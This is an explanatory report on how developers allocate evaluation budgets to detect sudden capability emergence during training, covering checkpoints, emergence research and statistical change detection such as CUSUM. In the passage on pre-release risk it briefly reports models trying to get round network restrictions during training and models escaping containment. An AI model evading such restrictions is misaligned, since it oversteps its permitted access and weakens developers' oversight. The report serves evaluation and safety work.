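# Allocating Evaluation Effort to Detect Sudden Capability Emergence During AI Training

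## Testing a model while it is being trained

A large language model acquires its abilities over weeks or months of training. Its developer doesn't program them in, and so has to test a half-trained model to find out whether it can break into a computer network or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so developers run them rarely, and a model can gain an ability between one test and the next. Emergence is sudden when a capability goes from nearly absent to clearly present over a stretch of training that is short compared with the gap between tests. Developers have to decide how to spend a limited testing budget so that evaluators notice such a rise soon, without too many false alarms.

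### Training, checkpoints and loss

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. In post-training, the developer makes the model more useful by fine-tuning it on example answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score and shifts toward whatever scored well. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes post-training that makes behaviours the model can already produce more reliable from post-training that expands the range of behaviours it can produce, and argues that the name of the method doesn't show which has happened. Testing for new abilities therefore has to continue during post-training.

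During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints (companies often say "snapshots"), which evaluators can test later. Pythia, a family of small open models, has unusually many. Each run comes with 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Most of the expense is in testing checkpoints, because storing them is cheap.

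The number that developers watch continuously is the training loss. For text, it is the average, over all N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

Training loss is an average over all tokens, so its usually smooth curve can hide a sudden gain in one ability. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 100,000, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 5 to 0.1, where zero is perfect prediction. The overall loss falls by only about 0.00005, which is too small to notice among the curve's ordinary fluctuations.

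Experiments show that abrupt changes can occur during training even when the loss curve is smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) broke the loss down by individual example and by direction of change in the model's parameters, and found many abrupt breakthroughs, most of which disappear in the averaged curve. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual abilities in Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size from different random starting points. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at a time that varied from run to run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes,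 and larger models learned it earlier on average. These are tiny models and one-token tasks, far from anything a safety team worries about.

Loss is still of some use as a guide. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models learned certain recall abilities after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but models of every size learned a given ability at about the same pretraining loss (roughly 0.065 for one ability and a little over 0.1 for another). Loss may therefore help predict when an ability will appear, provided that someone already knows the loss at which it does. Nobody knows this for an ability that no earlier model has had.

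Effective compute is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent, adjusted for better algorithms and data. If a new recipe reaches the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, lists such "compute multipliers" among the signs that a planned run may bring a large jump in capability. Effective compute is useful for spacing tests because a model can improve more in a week under a better recipe than in a week under the old one, and some developers' rules use it to set the interval between tests. But if researchers estimate the multiplier from overall loss, they can miss a sudden gain in one skill, because overall loss averages over many.

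### Cheap tests and expensive ones

A screening test is a cheap automated test that a developer can run at almost every checkpoint, such as a question set or a batch of coding tasks with automatic grading. Published benchmarks give a rough idea of the cost. *Risky-Bench* (2026) reports that about 1,000 agent runs cost $50 to $500, depending on the model. The evaluation in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), 400 questions with five trials each, takes one to three hours and costs about $250. For *SecProbe* (2026), a set of 353 cybersecurity tasks, running nine models once with each of two agent set-ups costs about $5,000, or a little under $300 per combination. These are prices for outsiders. A developer testing its own checkpoints uses its own computing time instead, probably on a similar scale.

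A full evaluation is an expensive test that uses careful elicitation, long tasks or expert graders. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated comparisons take days, while in-depth tests of a model near a level of concern take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need investigation. Simulations of a whole attack scenario with human participants may not be feasible for every model.

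Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much staff time testing can take. In one trial, twelve PhD-level biologists each had 16 hours to write a protocol, with the model's help, for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric, and the trial also included comparison groups. Ten people took part in another 16-hour trial. More than a dozen experts probed the model for help with biological weapons, and a separate assessment of its behaviour used many hundreds of expert hours.

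Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on multiple snapshots. The human trials and expert probing took too long to repeat that way, so the company ran them on one earlier snapshot, chosen partly on the automated results. This was a sensible allocation of effort, but it means that the assurance that the released model was no more dangerous than the one the experts saw depends on the automated tests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that techniques for using nearby snapshots as stand-ins are not yet reliable.

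Much of the expense comes from elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Without it, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the test failed to bring it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) more than doubled the model's performance on one task. Models with safety training may also refuse to answer, so evaluators keep "helpful-only" versions without safeguards. A checkpoint from early in training may need fine-tuning before a benchmark result means anything, which is extra work that the finished model doesn't need.

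Computing time has become the most visible cost of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the allowance rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the allowance raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so equal gains required exponentially more tokens. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. The average attempt cost only about $10, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and many repeats. Running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 for one capability at one checkpoint.

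AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A test with a token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for risk. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no plateau. Nearly all of this evidence comes from hacking and software, where an agent can check its own work. On a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual token allowance. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a plateau may reflect the test set-up instead of the model.

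Evaluators usually compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer has to act, for instance by adding safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model past CB-1 and short of CB-2, with some uncertainty.

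Thresholds are hard to turn into numbers, and different kinds of tests can give conflicting results. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable capability. In the virus-recovery trial, the mark was an average below 1.8 critical failures out of 18, but the group using the model averaged 4.3. An evaluator with only the automated tasks would have raised an alarm that the human trial did not support.

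False alarms are tolerable in a screening test because an unnecessary follow-up does less harm than a missed dangerous capability. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), applies this reasoning by calling for in-depth evaluations when preliminary ones can't rule out a hazardous capability. But under the quoted rule, the developer commits to elicitation only in the in-depth evaluations, which won't take place if the preliminary ones bring out too little of what the model can do.

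### Why testing before release is too late

A test shortly before release is early enough for some dangers, such as misuse by people with few resources, which becomes a serious concern only once a model is widely available. The Frontier Model Forum treats other abilities differently because they can do harm while the model is still inside the company. These are acting autonomously, deceiving the people who run the tests, and anything that a sophisticated adversary might steal the model to get.

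Companies also use their models internally well before releasing them to the public. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. It first held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no reason to stop, and the most concerning behaviours surfaced only later, during monitored use. The check looked mainly at behaviour, so it is indirect evidence about tests of ability. But some of Anthropic's explanations for what the check missed would apply to both kinds of test. Finding rare events takes a great many transcripts, and the automated tests did not imitate very long tasks well.

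A model can do harm while it is still being trained. The same company reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports failures during limited internal use that its existing evaluations had not captured. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* covers two July 2026 disclosures about models that the public never had access to. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with what the models can do. Some models may never be released to the public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August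 2026 assessment, Zvi points to a model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but is for internal use only, so a rule that tied testing to release would never apply to it.

### The allocation problem

So the tests have to come during training, and there is not enough money to run them all. Each test uses up part of a fixed budget, and the evaluator has to choose:

- the checkpoint to test;
- the capability to test for;
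- the difficulty of the tasks;
- the depth of elicitation.

The evaluator must stay within a budget while trying to raise an alarm soon after a capability appears, with few false alarms and few misses (capabilities that appear but that no test detects). The testing has to be planned before anyone knows which capability will change, or when. Tests that are too easy or too hard can fail to detect progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100 per cent on one of Anthropic's hacking benchmarks, so that benchmark has no room to show further gains. On a test far beyond its level, a model may keep scoring zero even as it improves.

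Finding when an ability emerged is much easier after training has finished. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search, testing a checkpoint in the middle of the run, discarding the half that could not contain the change, and repeating. Eight tests are enough for 154 checkpoints. The method requires a finished run and an ability that persists once it appears. An evaluator on day 40 of a live run has no day-80 checkpoint to test, and abilities in large models don't always persist. Different snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 were strongest in different areas, some in weapons-related science and others in hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted scores from any snapshot in its final assessment.

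A small example with invented prices shows how tight the budget gets. A training run lasts 100 days and saves one checkpoint a day. The developer worries about 20 capabilities, which makes 2,000 pairs of checkpoint and capability. Screening one pair takes a few hours and costs $250. Fully evaluating one pair takes a week and costs $25,000, of which perhaps $10,000 is for computing and the rest for experts. Fully evaluating every pair would cost $50 million, but the whole budget is $750,000.

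| Screening schedule for all 20 capabilities | Screening tests | Cost of screening | Full evaluations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | 2,000 | $500,000 | 10 |
| Every second checkpoint | 1,000 | $250,000 | 20 |
| Every fifth checkpoint | 400 | $100,000 | 26 |
| None | 0 | $0 | 30 |

Cutting the screening by four-fifths allows only sixteen more full evaluations, and the new total of 26 is still very few for 2,000 pairs. A full evaluation also takes a week, so one that starts on day 40 ends on day 47, when the model is seven checkpoints further on. Screening also creates extra work. If each screening test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 2,000 tests will produce about twenty false alarms, twice as many as the ten remaining full evaluations can check.

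## What makes the appearance of a capability sudden

The faster a capability rises, the more an evaluator can miss between two tests. Let S(t) be the model's success rate at training step t on one fixed test, with the same elicitation every time. The width of the rise is the stretch of training over which S(t) goes from a low mark for "nearly absent", such as 5 per cent, to a high mark for "clearly present", such as 50 per cent. A width of two days is sudden for someone who tests weekly but gradual for someone who tests every three hours, so suddenness depends on the testing schedule as well as on the model. Sudden and slow rises both have a point of emergence, which is the first step at which the model meets a criterion fixed in advance.

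Researchers use "emergence" more loosely than this, for jumps with any of at least four causes. A single observed jump can have more than one of them.

| Kind of jump | What the evaluator compares | Does a finer score smooth it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Across model sizes | Separate models, from small to large | Sometimes |
| During training | Successive checkpoints of one run | Not if the model itself changes abruptly |
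| From the scoring rule | Models or checkpoints, under an all-or-nothing score | Yes |
| From elicitation | The same model before and after better prompting, tools or fine-tuning | Rarely; rerunning old checkpoints exposes it |

### Jumps between models of different sizes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' trend would not have predicted it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did clearly better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the architecture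 was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design. Flat scores up to the largest model tested are therefore weak evidence about how the next one will score.

These curves have few points, each of which is a separate finished model. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite a series in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The series has no model between the last two, so accuracy could have risen suddenly or gradually between them. The same survey describes a study by Sun and Wang that pooled more than 5,700 public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling models trained with different recipes would also blur a jump that came at a different size for each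 recipe.

Someone testing a single training run needs to know whether a capability that jumps between model sizes also jumps during training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On four exam and mathematics benchmarks, all three models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss, which suggests that each passes through the same stages during its own run. Improvement began abruptly at 2.2 but was gradual after that, so fairly widely spaced tests might have caught it in good time. The 2.2 threshold is specific to the study's text mixture and tokenizer, so other developers can't apply it to their own models.

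### Jumps made by the scoring rule

Suppose a task needs 30 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability p³⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens out of 30, on average | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 55% |

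Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from top to bottom, while success on the whole task rises more than 400-fold. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 has an 88 per cent chance of scoring zero.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a general argument on this arithmetic. It has four premises:

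1. As models grow, the loss per token falls smoothly. For illustration they use a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative.
2. The probability of the right token is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many benchmarks give credit only if every token is right, which raises that probability to the power of the answer's length. Multiple-choice scoring turns it into a step, because an option earns nothing until it becomes the model's favourite.
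4. Test sets are small and large models are few, so low scores register as zero and the steep part of the curve gets only a point or two.

A jump could appear on the graph because of how answers are scored, even if nothing abrupt had happened in any model. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this by rescoring GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to get the right answer. Under this measure, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact matching. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, exact matching and multiple choice accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities.

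The third premise assumes that errors are independent. According to a footnote in the paper, this is false, but the approximation fits the published curves well enough. The first premise is more vulnerable, because a smooth average loss can hide a jump on one task. Schaeffer and colleagues showed gradual improvement for arithmetic, but other abilities must be checked separately, and some do not improve gradually. Du and colleagues repeated their two exam benchmarks with continuous scores, including the model's probability for the correct option, and the turning point remained. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from synthetic biographies mixed into web text. The validation loss itself showed sharp transitions, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose.

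The smoother score may also measure the wrong thing. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the right answer to a sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 are equally far off by edit distance, though 22 is the better attempt. A score that ignores the structure of a task can improve steadily without showing that the model is any closer to doing the task.

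The argument explains many reported jumps, but not all of them. Evaluators should record a finer score in either case, since doing so takes little extra work and can show progress while the strict score is still near zero. The jump in whole-task success still matters, because if an attack needs all 30 steps, the model becomes much more useful to an attacker when its chance of completing them rises from 0.1 per cent to 55 per cent. Partial credit helps the evaluator anticipate that rise but does not make it any smaller.

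### Jumps during training

Researchers train small networks on artificial data with a known structure to test whether abrupt changes can occur regardless of how performance is scored. Lubana and colleagues invented a language with a grammar and rules about which properties things can have (a telephone can't walk). Their model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its success at matching subjects, verbs and objects rose from almost nothing to perfect. The loss dropped sharply at the same point, which an all-or-nothing score can't explain. Soon afterwards, the model improved at unscrambling sentences and at writing them from given words.

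For this reason they call a capability emergent only when performance jumps on several tasks together and the model has just learned some structure that those tasks share. If large models work the same way, dangerous capabilities may arrive in clusters, and an alarm on one is a reason to test related capabilities.

Their percolation account concerns a later stage, when the model began to accept pairings that it had never seen. Imagine a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other, and a line for every pairing in the training data. While lines are few, the graph consists of small islands. As random lines accumulate, the islands join, and past a threshold one connected cluster takes in a large part of the graph. The model can then infer that an entity in the cluster may have properties it has never appeared with. For E entities and K properties, the threshold comes when the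 share of possible lines present reaches about

1 / √(E × K)

One class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the formula gives roughly 400 lines out of a possible 162,000. Data arrives at a steady rate, but what the model can infer from it changes abruptly. When the researchers added properties, the transition came later, as the theory predicts. But performance after the transition grew only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data, so percolation is a better explanation for why improvement starts suddenly than for why performance would rise suddenly.

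Michaud and colleagues' quantisation model reconciles such jumps with smooth loss curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in this model, a network learns many separate skills, each perhaps abruptly. The skills occur at different frequencies in the data, and the many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve. If that is right, the smooth loss in Schaeffer and colleagues' first premise is no evidence against jumps, because many jumps would produce it. A finer, continuous score can hide a jump in the same way if it is averaged over thousands of unrelated tasks.

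Grokking is a more extreme delay, best known from small networks that learn modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, as on a clock face). The network soon gets its training examples right, but fails on new ones for a long time before rather suddenly getting them right too. Barez and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues examined the internals of such networks and found that the general method had grown gradually throughout the plateau in test accuracy, alongside the memorised answers, and that accuracy jumped when the method was complete and the memorised answers fell away. Abrupt behaviour can therefore have a gradual cause, which gives some hope that measurements inside the network could provide a warning. But grokking experiments usually go over a small dataset many times, unlike most language-model pretraining, and the survey finds no demonstration that their quantitative results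 apply to such pretraining.

### The same jump at different times

Baherwani and colleagues found jumps in Pythia models that are hard to attribute to scoring, because each task required only one token and the jumps were in that token's probability, which is a continuous measure. For most of a training run, neighbouring checkpoints are only 0.7 per cent of the run apart. The researchers dated emergence to the first step at which the correct token became the model's most likely next token.

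Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed (which sets the starting weights), so the differences in when they learned to continue a repeated sequence were due to chance. Whether a run counts as having learned the task also depends on the criterion. All ten of the largest models solved the single example used for the main result, but only seven solved every one of the several examples used in a follow-up. Within one run, the model solved different examples of the same task at different training steps, so a score averaged over many examples would rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

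The researchers trace the timing to attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and this recovered most of the missing performance. They guess that each component searches separately for a useful pattern. This would make the moment of success partly luck and explain why larger models, with more components searching, tend to succeed sooner.

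Luck also affects whether a model has an ability at the end of training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that succeeded and another that mostly failed, and the split remained under a continuous score based on loss. As size increased, the proportion of successful runs mostly rose smoothly, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. On a counting task, the researchers could pick one random seed for which performance appeared to jump suddenly with size and another for which it appeared to rise linearly.

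A developer usually has only one large run, which is a single draw from such a distribution. An earlier run can suggest roughly when to expect a capability, but a single test at the step where the last model gained it could easily come too early or too late. If a smaller pilot model never gained the capability, that is little reassurance that a larger one won't, since larger models succeed more often. All of this evidence comes from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters on elementary tasks, and nobody knows whether the timing varies as much for capabilities such as hacking in a frontier model. Where the model itself changes this abruptly, testing more often will shorten the delay before detection, while a finer score won't help much.

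### Jumps made by better elicitation

A score can also jump without any change to the model. Changing the token limit can cause this, as AISI's hacking results showed, and so can changing the prompt. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models of about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but helped at around 70 billion. An evaluator who drops a technique because it fails on an early checkpoint may therefore be discarding one that would have worked later.

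A model can also know a subject but score poorly because it doesn't answer in the required format. Zhao and colleagues reset the top layer of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with some exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mix, one group of copies scored close to zero, well below the 25 per cent that guessing would earn, because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers. A checkpoint that learns to reply with a letter can gain 25 points without knowing any more about the subject.

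Partial credit may not help here, because an answer in the wrong form can score badly under that scheme too. Rerunning the improved test on older checkpoints helps more. If they also score well, the capability emerged earlier than the evaluator thought. If only the newest checkpoint scores well, the model has changed, though the change may be in how it responds to the improved test rather than in the underlying skill. Without this check, an evaluator who upgrades the agent's tools on day 40 may raise a false alarm over the resulting jump in scores. Fine-tuning makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it changes the model's weights and enough of it can teach the capability.

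### Capabilities that appear and then vanish

Some abilities do not last, although Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that their models kept each ability once they had it. Berti and colleagues note that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, can be transient. Barez and colleagues mention "ungrokking", in which a network that had learned the general rule goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. They also describe language models whose predictions matched human reading times best at one stage of training and less well afterwards, even as the models kept getting better at predicting text.

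If a dangerous capability appears and disappears between two tests, the evaluator will miss it, even with a thorough examination of the finished model. The checkpoint that had the capability may still be in storage, where someone could steal it or resume training from it. A low score after a high one is therefore a poor reason to cancel an alarm. The evaluator can retest the saved checkpoint that scored high, using the same elicitation. If the score is high again, the capability was real and later training removed or hid it. Otherwise, the first result was probably noise.

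## Detection delay: how often to test and how many questions to ask

In a training run, a capability emerges at a point ν that the evaluator doesn't know, and the evaluator's rule raises an alarm at a point T. If T comes after ν, the detection delay is T − ν. If T comes before ν, the alarm is false. The evaluator misses the emergence if the run ends or the capability disappears before any alarm. The evaluator can shorten the delay by running more tests, which costs money, or by using a more sensitive rule, which produces more false alarms.

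### The delay from spacing alone

Suppose the evaluator tests at a fixed interval Δ and every test gives the right answer immediately. If a capability is equally likely to emerge at any moment between two tests, the average detection delay is Δ/2 and the worst is Δ. Testing every fifth daily checkpoint therefore gives an average delay of 2.5 days and a worst case of 5. The time needed to run the test adds to this delay, so a full evaluation that takes a week raises the average to 9.5 days.

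Equal gaps are best unless there is a reason for unequal ones. If the gaps are Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, in a run of length L, the capability emerges in gap i with probability Δᵢ/L and then waits Δᵢ/2 on average. The overall average is

Σ Δᵢ² / 2L

For a fixed number of tests, this sum is smallest when the gaps are equal. Two tests on days 50 and 100 of a 100-day run give an average delay of 25 days, compared with 34 days for tests on days 80 and 100.

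A good reason for unequal gaps is that the capability is more likely to emerge in one part of the run, or that delay does more harm there. Let c be the cost of a test, h the chance per day that the capability emerges, and k the cost of each day's delay. Testing then costs c/Δ a day and delay costs hkΔ/2 a day, and the total is lowest when

Δ = √(2c / hk)

With a $250 screening test, a 1-in-200 chance of emergence each day (h) and a cost of $10,000 per day of delay (k), the best interval is about 3.2 days. Nobody knows h or k precisely, but the interval varies with the inverse square root of each, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by only a factor of two.

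### Steps, days or multiples of compute

The evaluator also has to choose a unit for the interval between tests. During steady pretraining, counting days or training steps gives the same schedule. The schedules differ when hardware fails, when the developer changes the amount of data per step, or when reinforcement learning begins and one step can involve many long attempts at a task. Steps and compute track the model's learning more closely than days do, but days matter more for harms that build up over time, such as those from staff using the model inside the company.

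A third option is to test each time training compute has grown by some factor r. The worst delay is then r − 1 times the compute already spent when the capability emerged. Covering a run from 1 per cent of its compute to the end takes 7 tests if r is 2 and about 48 if r is 1.1. Doubling works badly within a single run. On a 100-day run that uses compute at a constant rate, the last two tests fall on days 50 and 100, so a capability that emerges on day 51 goes undetected for 49 days. If r is 4, the last three-quarters of the run has no test until the end. Large values of r make more sense between generations of models, where compute grows by multiples.

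Reliability engineers face a similar choice when they schedule inspections of products for failure. *Planning Life Tests in which Units are Inspected for Failure* (1986) describes equal spacing in the logarithm of time as an attractive alternative to equal spacing in time when the failure rate falls with age. The equivalent in training would be abilities that appear mostly at the start, as elementary grammar seems to. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, followed a small model through 30,800 training steps and concluded that it had established its main grammatical structure by about step 6,000. They saved checkpoints more densely early on, when behaviour changes fastest. A capability such as hacking probably needs most of a run's training before it can appear, so a schedule copied from studies of grammar would put most of its tests too early.

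### Noise in a single check

Real tests are noisy. Suppose a model succeeds on 2 per cent of questions before a capability emerges and on 20 per cent afterwards. The evaluator asks 50 questions at a checkpoint and raises an alarm at five or more successes. Before emergence, the model averages one success and triggers a false alarm 0.3 per cent of the time. After emergence, it averages ten successes, and the test misses the emergence about 1.9 per cent of the time.

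For one check those are excellent odds. Over 100 checkpoints and 20 capabilities, however, the evaluator runs 2,000 checks and can expect about six false alarms. Moving the mark changes the balance:

| Successes needed for an alarm | False alarms in 2,000 checks | Chance that one check overlooks the capability | Extra delay, as a share of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 5 | 6 | 1.9% | 2% |
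| 6 | 1 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 10% | 12% |

The values in the last column are small because a capability that lasts can still be detected at the next check. If each check fails to detect it with probability q, the average extra delay is q/(1 − q) intervals. Raising the mark from five to six is worthwhile because it removes five of the six false alarms and adds only about 3 per cent of an interval to the average delay. However, a capability that soon disappears may be gone before the next check, so if the first check fails to detect it, it may never be detected.

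The figures in the table also depend on the size of the jump. If success rises only to 10 per cent, a check with the mark at seven detects it 23 per cent of the time.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

These rules look only at the latest check, as did the first control charts, which Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s and 1930s. Such rules are simple but, as Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, they can be very slow to find small changes because they throw away earlier results. Page's cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total W instead:

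1. Start with W = 0.
2. Score each answer by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of its probability after emergence divided by its probability before. In the example, a success scores log(0.20/0.02) = +2.30 and a failure scores log(0.80/0.98) = −0.20.
3. Add the score to W, but never let W fall below zero: W = max(0, W + log-likelihood ratio).
4. Raise the alarm when W passes a fixed level b.

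A success followed by five failures leaves W at about 1.3, and a second success raises it to 3.6. After a single success, about a dozen failures bring W back to zero.

The method works because the average score per question changes sign, from −0.15 before emergence to +0.30 after. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes this as a change in drift, in which the sum tends to fall before the change and climbs after it. The floor at zero stops old failures from piling up. Without it, 1,000 questions before emergence would take the sum to about −150, and the model would need to answer about 500 more after emergence to bring it back to zero.

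The alarm level comes from the false-alarm rate that the evaluator will accept. Let γ be the mean time to a false alarm, counted here in questions. Halme and Koivunen give a simple guarantee: with an alarm level of b, the mean time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ, so it is enough to set b = log γ. For a γ of one million, b is 13.8. The average delay is then roughly

log(γ) / D

where D is the average score per question after emergence. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much each question tells the evaluator about which of the two success rates is the true one. In the example,

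D = 0.20 × 2.30 − 0.80 × 0.20 ≈ 0.30 nats

A nat is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural. The delay is about 46 questions. When γ is large, no other rule with the same protection against false alarms can have a much shorter worst-case average delay.

The 2,000 checks of 50 questions each total 100,000 questions. With a γ of one million for each capability, the evaluator can expect at most about 0.1 false alarms in the whole programme. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, cutting false alarms by another factor of ten adds only about eight questions to the delay.

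What matters more is D, which depends on the starting rate as well as on the size of the jump:

| Success rate before and after | D, nats per question | Approximate delay in questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 50% | 1.27 | 11 |
| 2% to 20% | 0.30 | 46 |
| 2% to 10% | 0.084 | 164 |
| 30% to 48% | 0.071 | 195 |

The second and fourth rows both describe a gain of 18 percentage points, but the gain from 30 per cent takes four times as many questions to detect. When a model has almost never succeeded before, each success is strong evidence of a change.

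An evaluator has to tune the CUSUM's scores before knowing how large the jump will be, so it is sensible to tune them to the smallest jump worth catching. A CUSUM tuned to a jump to 20 per cent can miss jumps to less than about 8 per cent, because its sum tends to drift downward when the true success rate is below that level. Tuning it to 10 per cent lowers that rate to 5 per cent, and detecting a jump to 20 per cent then takes only slightly more questions, about 54 instead of 46.

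Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe two methods that don't require choosing the size of the jump in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio method estimates the new success rate from past results each time it updates the sum. The mixture method averages over a range of possible rates. As false alarms become rarer, both methods get closer to the speed of a CUSUM that was given the right rate from the start. They have to keep past results instead of a single running total, but for a few hundred checkpoints this takes almost no extra memory or computation.

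CUSUM is designed for the worst case, a change at the very start of monitoring, when the sum is zero. In simulations by Halme and Koivunen, the related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure had a longer worst-case delay but detected many later changes faster. The procedure may therefore suit an evaluator who expects a capability to emerge late in the run. Halme and Koivunen also describe a version of CUSUM for cases where each further day of delay does more harm than the last. This version adds a small constant to the sum at every observation, so the alarm tends to come sooner.

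### A few large checks or many small ones

Suppose the evaluator can ask an average of ten questions a day about one capability, either ten at each daily checkpoint or 50 every fifth day. The table gives the average detection delay when the capability emerges at a random moment, calculated from the formulas above and the binomial distribution.

| Plan | Jump to 20% | Jump to 10% | Mean questions to a false alarm |
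|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day, alarm at 4 successes in one day | 8 days | 78 days | 330,000 |
| 10 a day, CUSUM tuned to 10% | 5 days | 16 days | At least 1,000,000 |
| 50 every fifth day, alarm at 7 successes | 3 days | 19 days | 830,000 |

Judging each small daily check on its own is the worst plan by every measure. On a 100-day run, it would probably not detect the smaller jump in time to be useful.

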